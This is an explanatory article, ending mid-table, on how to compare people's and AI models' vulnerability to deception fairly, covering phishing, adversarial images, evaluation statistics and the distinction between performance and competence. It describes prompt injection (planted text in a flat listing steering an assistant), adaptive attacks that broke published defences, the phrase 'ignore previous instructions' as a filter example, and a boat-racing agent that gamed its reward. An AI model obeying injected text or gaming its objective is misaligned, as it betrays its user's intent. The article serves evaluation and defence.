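# How to compare human and machine vulnerability fairly

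## What is compared when people and models are attacked

Attackers deceive people with forged emails, fake websites and false phone calls. They deceive AI models with doctored images and with instructions hidden in web pages and documents the models read. Researchers, companies and journalists often compare people with models and report which are easier to fool, but the answer depends a good deal on the test method.

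Take an invented headline: "5% of staff clicked, 20% of agents obeyed". An agent here is an AI model that can act for its user, for instance by browsing the web or sending email. On a quick reading, the agents are four times as easy to fool as the staff. But the headline means very little until its reader knows:

- who the staff were, and whether they had just sat through security training;
- which models ran the agents, and what filters and approval steps stood around them;
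- whether both groups got the same messages, and who wrote or picked them;
- whether the attackers could try again after a failure, and whether they saw how the target had responded;
- what else the staff and the agents had to do at the time;
- what "clicked" and "obeyed" stand for, since opening a link is a smaller thing than sending a stranger a bank statement;
- whether the percentages count people, messages or attempts.

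### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit or an accident can trigger. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists well over a dozen definitions of the term, many of which cover procedures and internal controls as well as software. A help desk that resets the password of anyone who can quote a staff number has a vulnerability even if no attacker has noticed it, and regardless of how often attacks succeed.

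An adversarial example is an input that someone has created or chosen to make a system give a wrong response. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) mentions a picture of a daisy that an image classifier labelled "jaguar" after a slight alteration. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), confines the term to inputs that mislead models. The wider definition given here also covers inputs that mislead people, such as a forged invoice that an accountant pays.

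A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that without one, a claim to have secured a system is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because an attacker with no limits can always win. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, describes two attackers. The weaker one does not know the agent's defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack. The stronger one may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack after each, but cannot look inside the agent.

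The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack achieves a stated outcome. If 8 of 40 agents forward a confidential file, the rate is 20%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because studies usually report the share of the attacker's *goals* that were achieved, however many attacks each goal took.

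Phishing uses a deceptive message to make a person click, disclose a secret or act for the attacker. A typical example is an email made to look like it came from a bank, with a link to a copy of the bank's login page. The definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry mostly concern the victim giving up sensitive information, so a study that counts clicks measures an earlier step.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts in material a model reads so that the model will follow the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find a flat. Text planted in one listing gets the assistant to recommend that flat regardless of the user's criteria. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model past its own restrictions.

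### Three questions

Someone who compares people with models may want to know which is safer in a given job, whether the two fail for the same reasons, or whether one has an ability the other lacks. Carlini and colleagues list three related motives for testing a model: defending against a real attacker, testing the worst case, and measuring the distance from human ability. They say the method should depend on the motive. Readers who see only two percentages in a headline tend to assume a motive for the comparison.

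To find out whether a person or a model is safer in a job, an evaluator needs results for the attacks likely in that job, with the usual safeguards on, including the damage each successful attack does. Vassilev and colleagues measure risk by both the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome, and severity can reverse a ranking based on success rates. Suppose a clerk falls for 4 in 100 fraudulent refund requests and can approve up to $10,000 each time, while an agent falls for 10 in 100 and a fixed rule caps its refunds at $500. If every successful fraud takes the full amount, a hundred attempts cost $40,000 with the clerk and $5,000 with the agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends limits of this sort, assuming that some attacks will get through. The evaluator also has to check the ordinary work, because a clerk could avoid all fraud by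 refusing every refund. The clerk and the agent don't need equal test conditions here, because they will not work under equal conditions.

To tell whether people and models fail for the same reasons, we need to know which items each got wrong, not just their overall scores. Suppose a person and a model each label 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so they would match on about 68. Error consistency measures how far the actual number of matches exceeds this figure, as a share of the largest possible excess. If they match on 84 images, error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If they mislabel exactly the same 20 images, it is 1.

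Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied this measure to 45 vision models. The models named the object in each of 80 filled silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories, as ten people had done in an earlier study. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 matched people's errors as closely as the people matched one another's. The sample of 80 images and ten people is small, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) offers confidence intervals for this measure.

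The difficulty of the items also matters. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, note that clear images produce too few errors to compare. When images are so degraded that people are guessing, people stop agreeing with each other, which leaves no human pattern for a model to match. In the distorted images analysed in the paper, people did better than chance in 54 of 65 conditions.

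People and models can also reach similar scores by quite different methods. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes an image network trained to tell closed outlines from open ones. The network scored 99.95% and people about 88%. Psychologists think that people do this by taking in the contour as a whole. The network may not have done so, since its accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines. A second network, which had access only to patches 33 pixels square, still reached close to 90%, so it is possible to do well on that set of images without using the whole contour.

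The same caution applies to phishing and prompt injection. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom outsiders try to mislead. The comparison is useful for designing safeguards but less reliable for explaining why attacks succeed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes language models as a technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. A clerk who pays a forged invoice is mistaken about who sent it, whereas a model that acts on a sentence in a web page may never have clearly separated the page's text from the instructions it was given.

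A claim that one side *lacks* an ability is the hardest to support. A person may fail because the picture went by too quickly, and a model may fail because its list of permitted labels did not include a sensible answer. Firestone therefore separates competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does in a test). To support the claim, experimenters have to show that the failures persist after they remove such obstacles on both sides. If an agent follows a hidden instruction but correctly labels the same text as an attack when its user asks, it had the ability to recognise attacks of that kind, though it may still be unsafe.

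Researchers disagree about how much a difference in behaviour reveals about the underlying decision process. Carlini and colleagues observed that attackers could reduce image classifiers with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, and took this to suggest that people and machines decide in fundamentally different ways. Firestone resists inferences of this kind. When the same insect frightens one person and fascinates another, nobody concludes that the two have different kinds of brain. By Firestone's argument, anyone who claims a deep difference between people and models must first rule out superficial ones, though a deep difference may still exist.

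### The parts of a comparison

Every comparison of human and machine vulnerability involves the systems, the test items, the attacker, the viewing or reading conditions, the form of the answer, the scoring, and the sample of people and models. Changing any of these can change the result.

"The system" can mean a bare model or a model with its instructions, tools and monitors. It can also mean an employee alone or an employee behind a spam filter. A study that compares a bare model with a well-protected employee measures the difference in protection as much as the difference in vulnerability between the model and the person.

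The test items have to be examples of what the study is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written to evaluate jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had complied. Acceptable answers to such requests still count as successful attacks, which inflates the model's attack success rate.

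The number of tries that the attacker gets can swamp everything else. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first figure allowed 392 responses per request and the second allowed one. With a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same arithmetic holds for people. If each phishing email has a 5% chance of getting a click, and the chances are independent, then 40% of staff will click at least once in ten emails. (They are unlikely to be independent, since some people are more trusting than others.)

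Differences in viewing conditions and answer format are easy to overlook because people and models seem to get the same picture. Human sight is sharp only near the centre of the gaze, as Firestone notes, whereas a model may receive an image that is equally sharp all over. An experimenter can show a person an image for a fraction of a second, but Funke and colleagues point out that this has no direct equivalent for a network that keeps no state over time. People can often describe what they see in their own words, while many image models must choose from a fixed set of labels.

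Scoring errors can make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give in to exactly half of all attacks, and an automatic judge that scores about 80% of each system's responses correctly. The paper's figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. It therefore underestimates the first system's attack success rate at 46% and overestimates the second's at 60%. This is a persistent problem in comparing people with agents, because a web server can log a person's click, but a person or a model has to read an agent's output and decide whether it complied.

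Finally, the samples differ, because testing a thousand employees covers a thousand different systems, while running one model a thousand times tests the same system repeatedly. One company's employees also don't represent people in general, just as one company's model doesn't represent AI in general.

### Average case and worst case

An average-case measurement takes items from some ordinary supply and reports how often the system fails on them. A worst-case measurement lets the attacker search, for every item, for the most damaging version that the threat model allows, and reports how the system does on those. For images, Carlini and colleagues write the worst case as the average, over images x with correct labels y, of

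max L(f(x′), y), taken over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε.

Here f(x′) is the model's answer to the altered image x′, L is the size of its error, D is the distance between the altered image and the original, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A researcher can estimate an average error from a few hundred samples, but the maximum usually cannot be calculated exactly, so the researcher reports the largest error that a particular search found.

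A system's failure rate in random tests can be far lower than its failure rate under attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. But an attacker who can work out which input causes the failure needs only one try.

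For a worst-case claim, results from several attacks also have to be combined image by image. Suppose three attacks each fool a model on 10 of 30 images, with no overlap between the sets. Each attack has a success rate of 33%, but an attacker who can choose the best of the three for each image succeeds on all 30, so the worst-case success rate across these attacks is 100%.

A successful attack proves more than a failed one. One success proves that a weakness exists under the conditions of the test. Some red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, aims only to show this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of existence proof, which need not yield a success rate. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind. A cleverer attack may succeed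 far more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

People are much harder to test repeatedly than models. A researcher can reset a model and try ten thousand versions of a message on it, but cannot return an employee to her state before the first email. The vulnerability figure for people is therefore usually an average over a few messages that someone thought plausible, while the figure for a model may come from a long search for the most effective one.

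## Performance and competence

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it in actual situations. People misspeak, get distracted and change plans halfway through a sentence, so a recording of their speech is only indirect evidence of the grammar they know.

Most readers stumble over the sentence "The email the clerk the bank hired opened contained malware," but with pencil and paper they can work out that the bank hired a clerk, the clerk opened an email and the email contained malware. The sentence follows the rules of English. Chomsky attributed the difficulty of such sentences to limited memory, because the reader has to hold one unfinished clause in mind while starting another inside it. "This is the bank that hired the clerk who opened the email" has more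 words but is easy to follow. Firestone points out that an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks knowledge of the language.

Psychologists who study infants and animals have a harder version of the problem, because their subjects cannot explain themselves. A baby who keeps dropping a favourite toy doesn't seem to know that unsupported objects fall, but may just have poor control of its hands. To rule this out, experimenters showed infants a sort of puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated unsupported. The infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. This conclusion assumes that a longer look means surprise, but clumsiness cannot explain the result.

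Better testing can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers never learns to speak, perhaps only because its vocal tract is unsuited to English sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but far fewer than children with similar experience, and never picked up the syntax. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the ability, because the experiment had removed the most obvious alternative explanation.

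### Firestone's three principles

Firestone wants researchers to treat machines as psychologists treat infants and chimpanzees, by making "species-fair" comparisons. These equalise or accommodate the limits that keep each system's performance from reflecting its competence. Firestone uses experiments on image recognition to derive three principles for such comparisons.

One way to make comparisons fairer is to give machines human limits. If a network receives detail that no human eye could resolve, experimenters can degrade its input, as one team did by putting a model of the retina in front of image networks. In video games, programs that beat the best players often use strategies that experts find senseless, but some of those programs have access to the whole map at once and react faster than any person can. Without these advantages, they might play more like people.

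Experimenters can make the comparison fairer by giving people the same limits as machines. They can make people choose from a classifier's fixed list of labels, as one study did with patterns that look like noise. They can also ask people for ranked answers, which classifiers give. One person might say that Michelangelo's *David* is a "man" and another might say "marble", even if each would give the other's word as a second choice. A researcher who records only first answers will miss that agreement.

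A fair comparison gives humans and machines each the version of the task that suits them. Psychologists who compare how rats, children and adults learn from rewards might give the rats water, the children stickers and the adults money. Giving all three money would be equal treatment, but the psychologists would find out little about how rats learn. Vision researchers have applied this principle by letting networks select their own image crops instead of reusing crops chosen for people.

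Firestone does not expect any one experiment to follow all three principles. The principles can also conflict. The more an experimenter tailors the task to humans and to machines, the less the two versions resemble each other, and the experimenter then has to argue that both still measure the same ability.

### Success without the ability

A high score can prove less than it seems to, as in a study by Funke and colleagues in which a network beat people at telling closed outlines from open ones. Each image contained a main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, among distracting lines. People saw two images in succession and chose the one with the closed outline. The network, ResNet-50, had trained on images of the same kind.

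The researchers then tried ResNet-50 on 15 altered sets of images without retraining it. It still did well when the outlines had more edges, when they were curved (up to a certain size) and when the distracting lines were gone. Only changes to the lines themselves, such as their width or colour, reduced it to guessing. People did about as well with white lines as with black ones.

The researchers also worked out how their second network did so well on the original images using only small patches. Every distracting line in the training images had long segments, so a loose end on a short segment was a sign that the main outline was open. The network could classify the images by detecting such ends, without using the outline's overall shape.

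ResNet-50 probably did not use the same trick as the small-patch network, because only the small-patch network failed when the researchers added shorter distracting lines. How ResNet-50 solved the task remains unclear. Funke and colleagues add that it would be equally hard to prove that ResNet-50 *lacks* the concept of a closed outline, since unfamiliar line widths might have kept it from applying a concept it had. The study shows only that a near-perfect score was not enough to establish the ability.

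In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found errors in both directions in the same models. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. They asked three AI models to state the rule as well as produce the answer. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the rule matched the grid the model produced in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

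When the models received the grids as numbers, with a digit for each colour, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or worked for an unintended reason. (In one puzzle, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes partly by the arbitrary digits that stood for their colours.) The figure for people was about 7%, but it could be as high as 26%, because the researchers could not classify another 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

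When o3 received pictures instead, it solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. On some puzzles, then, it found the rule but failed to carry it out, so like the infants with their toys, it could do more than its score suggested. The models often had trouble working out the grid's size from the image, which is a separate skill from abstract reasoning.

### Biased judges

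Fair testing also requires a realistic idea of what people can do. Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that critics of neural networks often measure them against an inflated picture of human ability. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation". In animal research, this bias led sceptics to compare children tested on a carer's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers through Plexiglas, and to overlook how much the lap might have helped the children.

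Buckner discusses a network that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to score by circling endlessly to collect bonuses, and never finished the race. Critics took such behaviour as a sign that networks lack common sense. Buckner replies that people have spent twelve hours at a stretch in the game *Fallout 4* building and dismantling copper statues to gain experience points, and nobody thinks that they have misunderstood the game. This shows that people exploit loopholes too, but it is weaker evidence that the two cases are alike. A *Fallout* player can usually say what the designers intended and go back to playing that way, while nothing in the boat example suggests that the network could do either.

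Buckner takes a more radical view of adversarial examples and questions whether the network is making a mistake at all. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained only on adversarial examples classified ordinary images well. When the researchers removed the features that made networks vulnerable, accuracy on ordinary images fell. These features may therefore be real regularities in the world that people cannot see. If so, a network that responds to them is not necessarily less intelligent than a person who doesn't.

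Both sides in these debates complain of double standards. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, and argues that the claim rested on overestimating people and underestimating models. In a dispute about grammar, Dentella and colleagues reported that three language models did little better than chance at judging whether sentences were grammatical, but Hu and colleagues re-evaluated the models and found human-like judgements. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered in *Reply to Hu et al* that using different standards for people and models makes the models look better than they are.

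Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two forms of bias against language models. One, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a model's failure always means that it lacks the ability in question. They list three kinds of obstacle that this assumption ignores:

- *Extra demands in the task.* A researcher can ask a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The comparison often yields better results, since answering questions about grammar takes more than following it.
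- *Too little computation.* One experimental model had to fill in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big to fit. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which was correct.
- *Interference.* Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can develop a general method and still give wrong answers, because answers that they memorised earlier get in the way.

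The other form of bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model has no real ability if it solves a problem differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a method no person uses. If the method works for any numbers, the model can add. A model that only looks up memorised sums cannot add, because it will fail on sums it has not seen. By this standard, ResNet-50 falls short because it stopped working when the lines changed, and it does not matter whether it processes outlines as people do.

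### Can "competence" excuse any failure?

A defender of a model could use these arguments to explain away every failure by blaming a bad prompt, too little time, or interference from some other mechanism. If no failure can count as evidence that the model lacks an ability, the claim that it has the ability is empty.

Some linguists reject the distinction between performance and competence for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself proposes that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. This at least gives researchers two things they can measure and compare.

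Chomsky's theory offers limited help here. He doubted that anyone would find a practical test that settles whether a sentence is grammatical, and judged proposed tests by whether they agreed with native speakers' intuitions. But we have no native speaker to consult about what an image network knows. Buckner adds that people can define an ability to suit their conclusions, and is suspicious of words like "real" and "genuine". Some critics have said that real learning requires being able to formally demonstrate what one has learned, which would mean that children do not really learn to walk.

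Still, when a defender names a specific obstacle, others can test the claim. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability. They discuss puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", on which language models have matched or beaten the average person. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

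If Webb and colleagues are right, models should recover when they get the tool. If the models don't recover, their explanation doesn't hold. The second condition is harder to settle by experiment, because someone could argue that keeping track of positions is part of solving the analogy.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) turns this kind of test into a general procedure for models that handle both images and text. It defines a model's capability on a task X as

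Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)).

Here X = 1 means the model succeeds, and A is the state of the earlier steps that the task depends on. The "do" means the experimenters set that state themselves. They measure the success rate when the model does the earlier steps itself, when they supply correct results for those steps, and when they supply wrong ones.

Suppose a model adds up the figures on photographed invoices correctly 40% of the time. If it reaches 90% when given a correct transcript of the figures, reading them was the main obstacle. If it reaches only 42%, reading was not the problem, and the defender needs another explanation. The help must not do the whole task. If the model is also given the total, a correct answer doesn't show that it can add.

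Researchers also have to apply the same rule to humans and machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of overlooking people's slips while counting every slip by a model. Researchers could discount slips for both, or count them for both under matched conditions.

A failure is good evidence of a real difference if it persists after experimenters have removed the obstacles that anyone has plausibly named, if people still succeed under comparable restrictions, and if the test items don't favour either side. Firestone thought that the trouble some image networks had in learning to tell whether two shapes are the same met this standard, but allowed that a more accommodating test might change that conclusion, as it might for Nim.

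The kind of help that works can also indicate whether a model lacks a capability or just fails to use it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs further training. Similarly, one accountant may spot forged invoices once someone reminds her to check the sender's address, while another may have no idea what to check.

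### Does this matter for security?

In one sense, the distinction between performance and competence doesn't matter. A company that pays a forged invoice does not get its money back when it learns that its agent could have recognised the forgery. Buckner thinks that networks may be right about some adversarial examples, but accepts that these examples are still just as much of a security threat.

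Fair testing can remove the weaknesses that attackers rely on. A fraudster who sends an "urgent" payment request at five on a Friday is counting on the clerk being tired and rushed, however much she knows about invoice fraud. A test that gives her a quiet room and plenty of time measures her knowledge better but is a worse guide to how much the company will lose. Similarly, an AI agent may spot hidden instructions in a short document but miss them in a long one. If attackers can choose the document's length, the risk depends on how the agent performs on long ones.

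However, a security team also needs to know how a defence will perform when the attacks change. A filter might block every prompt injection in a test only because each one contains the words "ignore previous instructions", and it would be useless once attackers rephrased. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked excellent against the attacks in their original evaluations. An evaluator can infer little about new attacks from a success rate without some idea of how the system achieved it.

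A fair comparison also depends on how general the system is. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Hernández-Orallo's view that evaluators should judge specialised systems by their tasks and more general systems by their abilities. An agent that only files invoices can be tested on a large sample of invoices, including forged ones. But an assistant with access to someone's email, browser and bank account will meet situations that no tester thought of.

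The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Suppose an agent obeys 20% of the instructions hidden in web pages, and its developers start marking all web text as external, without saying whether any of it is malicious. If the rate falls to 2%, much of the problem was that the agent could not tell where the text came from, and clearer marking is a simple improvement. If the rate only falls to 19%, the developers will have to retrain the agent or remove some of its permissions. Likewise, if clerks catch nearly all forged invoices when they have time to read them, a lighter workload will help more than another course on fraud.

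When the concern is misuse, a model's abilities are part of the danger. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that a model that fails a task may still be capable of it. A developer might ask a model to write malware, get useless code and decide that the model is harmless, when a better prompt would have produced working malware. Criminals will not stop at the first prompt, so before declaring a model incapable, testers should try a range of prompts and give the model the tools and computing time that an attacker could obtain.

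## What each system sees, and for how long

A person and a model can receive different images from the same file. The model usually gets the pixel values directly, while the person sees the image on a screen, sometimes for only a fraction of a second. The screen or the short viewing time can hide an attacker's change from the person.

### From the file to the eye

An ordinary image file uses eight bits per colour, so it stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A network can also take fractions. An attacker can raise one of these values from 120 to 120.3 and feed it directly to the network, but an 8-bit file or screen rounds it back to 120, so a person sees the original picture.

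In a well-known example, a network labelled a panda as a gibbon after a slight change to the picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that this change was smaller than one brightness level, so a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. An attacker limited to uploading such files could not have used it, and nobody could have seen it on an ordinary monitor.

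Larger changes reach the screen, but the eye may not resolve them. Vision scientists measure resolution in pixels per degree of visual angle, and one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, put the limit at 94 pixels per degree in central vision, higher than earlier estimates. They used a sliding display to vary the resolution continuously.

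How much the limit matters depends on how far people sit from the screen. In its laboratory sessions, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed people 17 inches from a screen 21.25 inches wide and 1,920 pixels across. That is about 27 pixels per degree, so people with good sight could make out individual pixels where they were looking. From five feet away, the same screen would have 94 pixels per degree, and a pattern of single-pixel changes would start to blend into a smooth surface.

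Vision gets much worse away from the point of gaze. *Foveated near-eye display for mixed reality using liquid crystal photonics* gives a limit of about 30 cycles per degree at the centre and 5 at 7.5 degrees from it. A cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe, which takes at least two pixels, so 5 cycles per degree corresponds to about 10 pixels per degree. On the laboratory screen, 7.5 degrees is only two and a quarter inches from the point of gaze, and the eye merges blocks of nearly three by three pixels there. People normally compensate by moving their eyes around the picture.

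A change that is "invisible to humans" may therefore be missing from the screen, or be too fine or faint for the eye to detect. Firestone argues that such a change cannot show that people and machines process information differently, because the people never received the information. But this doesn't explain every case. Elsayed and colleagues note that people still find no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation when researchers magnify it enough to be seen.

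Models lose information too. Several of the models that Kang and colleagues tested reduce every image to its central square, at 224 by 224 pixels. If a photo is twice as wide as it is high, this can cut off a quarter of the picture on each side, and the model will do badly on questions about things near the edges. Other models divide a large image into tiles and keep much more detail. Experimenters therefore need to report what reached the model as well as what reached the person.

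### Brief exposure and masking

Experimenters often show people a picture for less than a tenth of a second, partly because people are too good at naming ordinary objects. If they get 99% right when they have plenty of time, an attack that makes them slightly less sure may not cause a single error. People make more errors after a brief exposure, so a small effect is easier to detect.

The other reason for a very short exposure is that it should make a person's visual processing more like the network's. Many image networks are feedforward, which means that information passes through their layers once, in one direction. The brain's visual areas have far more connections running backwards than forwards, and a person who has time will also look around the picture. A very short exposure leaves little time for signals to travel back or for the eyes to move.

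The visual system keeps processing a picture for a moment after it disappears, so experimenters follow the picture with a mask, typically a patch of random noise, to cut that processing short.

The actual exposure time needs checking, because a screen may not be able to show a picture for exactly the time requested. A common screen draws a new frame 60 times a second, so it can show a picture for four frames (67 milliseconds) or five (83), but not for exactly 80. When Kang and colleagues asked for 80 milliseconds, people at home saw the picture for a median of 83.9 milliseconds. In the laboratory the median was 87.4, and 16% of exposures lasted more than 100 milliseconds, probably because the same browser was also recording where people looked.

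A feedforward network does the same calculations in the same order whether we say the image was shown for 80 milliseconds or an hour. Running it on a faster chip gives the same answer sooner.

Recurrent networks, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, come a little closer to having a viewing time. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) built one with five steps that learned how much weight to give each step in the final answer. They define the time it used as the average of the step numbers, using these weights. If steps 2 and 4 each contributed half of the answer, the time used would be 3.

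When the researchers covered a fifth of each image with a grey square, the network's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.7%, and its time used rose from 2.73 to 2.87. The network relied more on later steps for harder images, as a person might. But it always ran all five steps, so "time used" reflects which steps the answer came from, not how long the network processed the image.

Asking a model to imagine a short look doesn't work either. Kang and colleagues told 12 models to predict what a person would answer under various conditions, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of a model's answers, but its accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the conditions, compared with 14 points for people.

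### An attack designed to reach people

Elsayed and colleagues tried to make adversarial images whose alterations would still reach the brain when a person looked at them. They altered photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage so that networks would classify each one as the other member of its pair.

The researchers placed a retina-like layer in front of the networks so that the attack would not rely on detail that people could not see. The layer blurred the picture increasingly towards the edges, as the eye does when someone looks at the centre. They calculated the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and the distance between the viewer and the screen.

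The researchers also attacked ten networks at once. An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one the attacker has never seen, and they hoped this would extend to the brain. For the main test, they kept only images that fooled all ten. Each pixel value changed by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is easily visible and far more than in the panda example.

Thirty-eight people took part, though not all of them saw every pair. They sat 61 centimetres from the screen and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture replaced the cross for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by ten masks of 20 milliseconds each. The person then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

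Any visible change could make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers needed a control. They turned the same perturbation upside down and added it to the same picture. This kept the size and texture of the change, but it no longer lined up with features such as a cat's ears or a spider's legs. The flipped perturbation changed at most 1.5% of the answers given by two networks that were not used to build the attack.

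Most people did worse on the attacked pictures than on the flipped ones: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with the vegetables. The total was 61 of 91 comparisons; chance alone would give about 45. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for the vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

In another test, the picture showed something on neither button, so both answers were wrong. In all three groups, people still picked the attack's target label more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain this, since it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

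The effect was small, however. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. Compared with the flipped control, the attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) and lowered the accuracy of the two uninvolved networks by 72 to 89 points. It pushed people and networks in the same direction but had a much larger effect on the networks, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the networks could also give labels outside the pair.

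Elsayed and colleagues suspect that the retina layer and the use of several networks both mattered, and they show sample images that look less like the target without them. But they did not test people on images made without one or the other, so the study does not establish which part of the design caused the effect.

It is also weak evidence about people who have time to look. The researchers thought that most of their images would not fool an unhurried viewer, but they based this on their own inspection and, for one picture of a spider, an email survey of 13 participants. In a later untimed version with cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% on attacked images and 8.9% on the control, though the perturbations may simply have covered useful parts of the picture.

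If unhurried people do resist these images, the brain's backward connections may make people hard to fool in general, or people may have weaknesses of their own that an attack built on feedforward networks will not find. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the original photo, assuming that the perturbation had not changed what the picture showed. They checked this assumption with unhurried viewers. If those viewers had also seen a dog, the researchers could not have told whether the attack had fooled them or had turned the picture into one of a dog.

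### HumanVQA: the same questions under four conditions

Elsayed and colleagues tested people under time pressure throughout, so their main experiment can't show how much that mattered. Kang and colleagues varied the time pressure. They asked people and models questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Their study included no attacks, so it measures ordinary mistakes.

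The researchers took 96 questions from each of ten sets that developers use to test models, 960 in all, and reduced the options for each question to one right and one wrong answer. They showed each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked. A mask followed every picture, and the question always appeared after the mask. Sometimes the question also appeared before the picture.

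The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials. One hundred did the main experiment online and 20 did it in the laboratory. Another 33 answered 192 of the questions with their original, longer lists of options, and the effect of the viewing conditions persisted. Online participants had screens of different sizes, so they first held a credit card up to the screen and adjusted a box to match it, which let the software show pictures at a known physical size.

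The table gives the online results from the main experiment and the number of models, out of 20, that scored higher.

| What people got | Human accuracy | 95% interval | Models ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture for 80 ms, then question | 66.9% | 65.3–68.7% | 13 |
| Question, then picture for 80 ms | 68.7% | 66.9–70.5% | 13 |
| Picture without time limit, then question | 75.8% | 73.9–77.5% | 7 |
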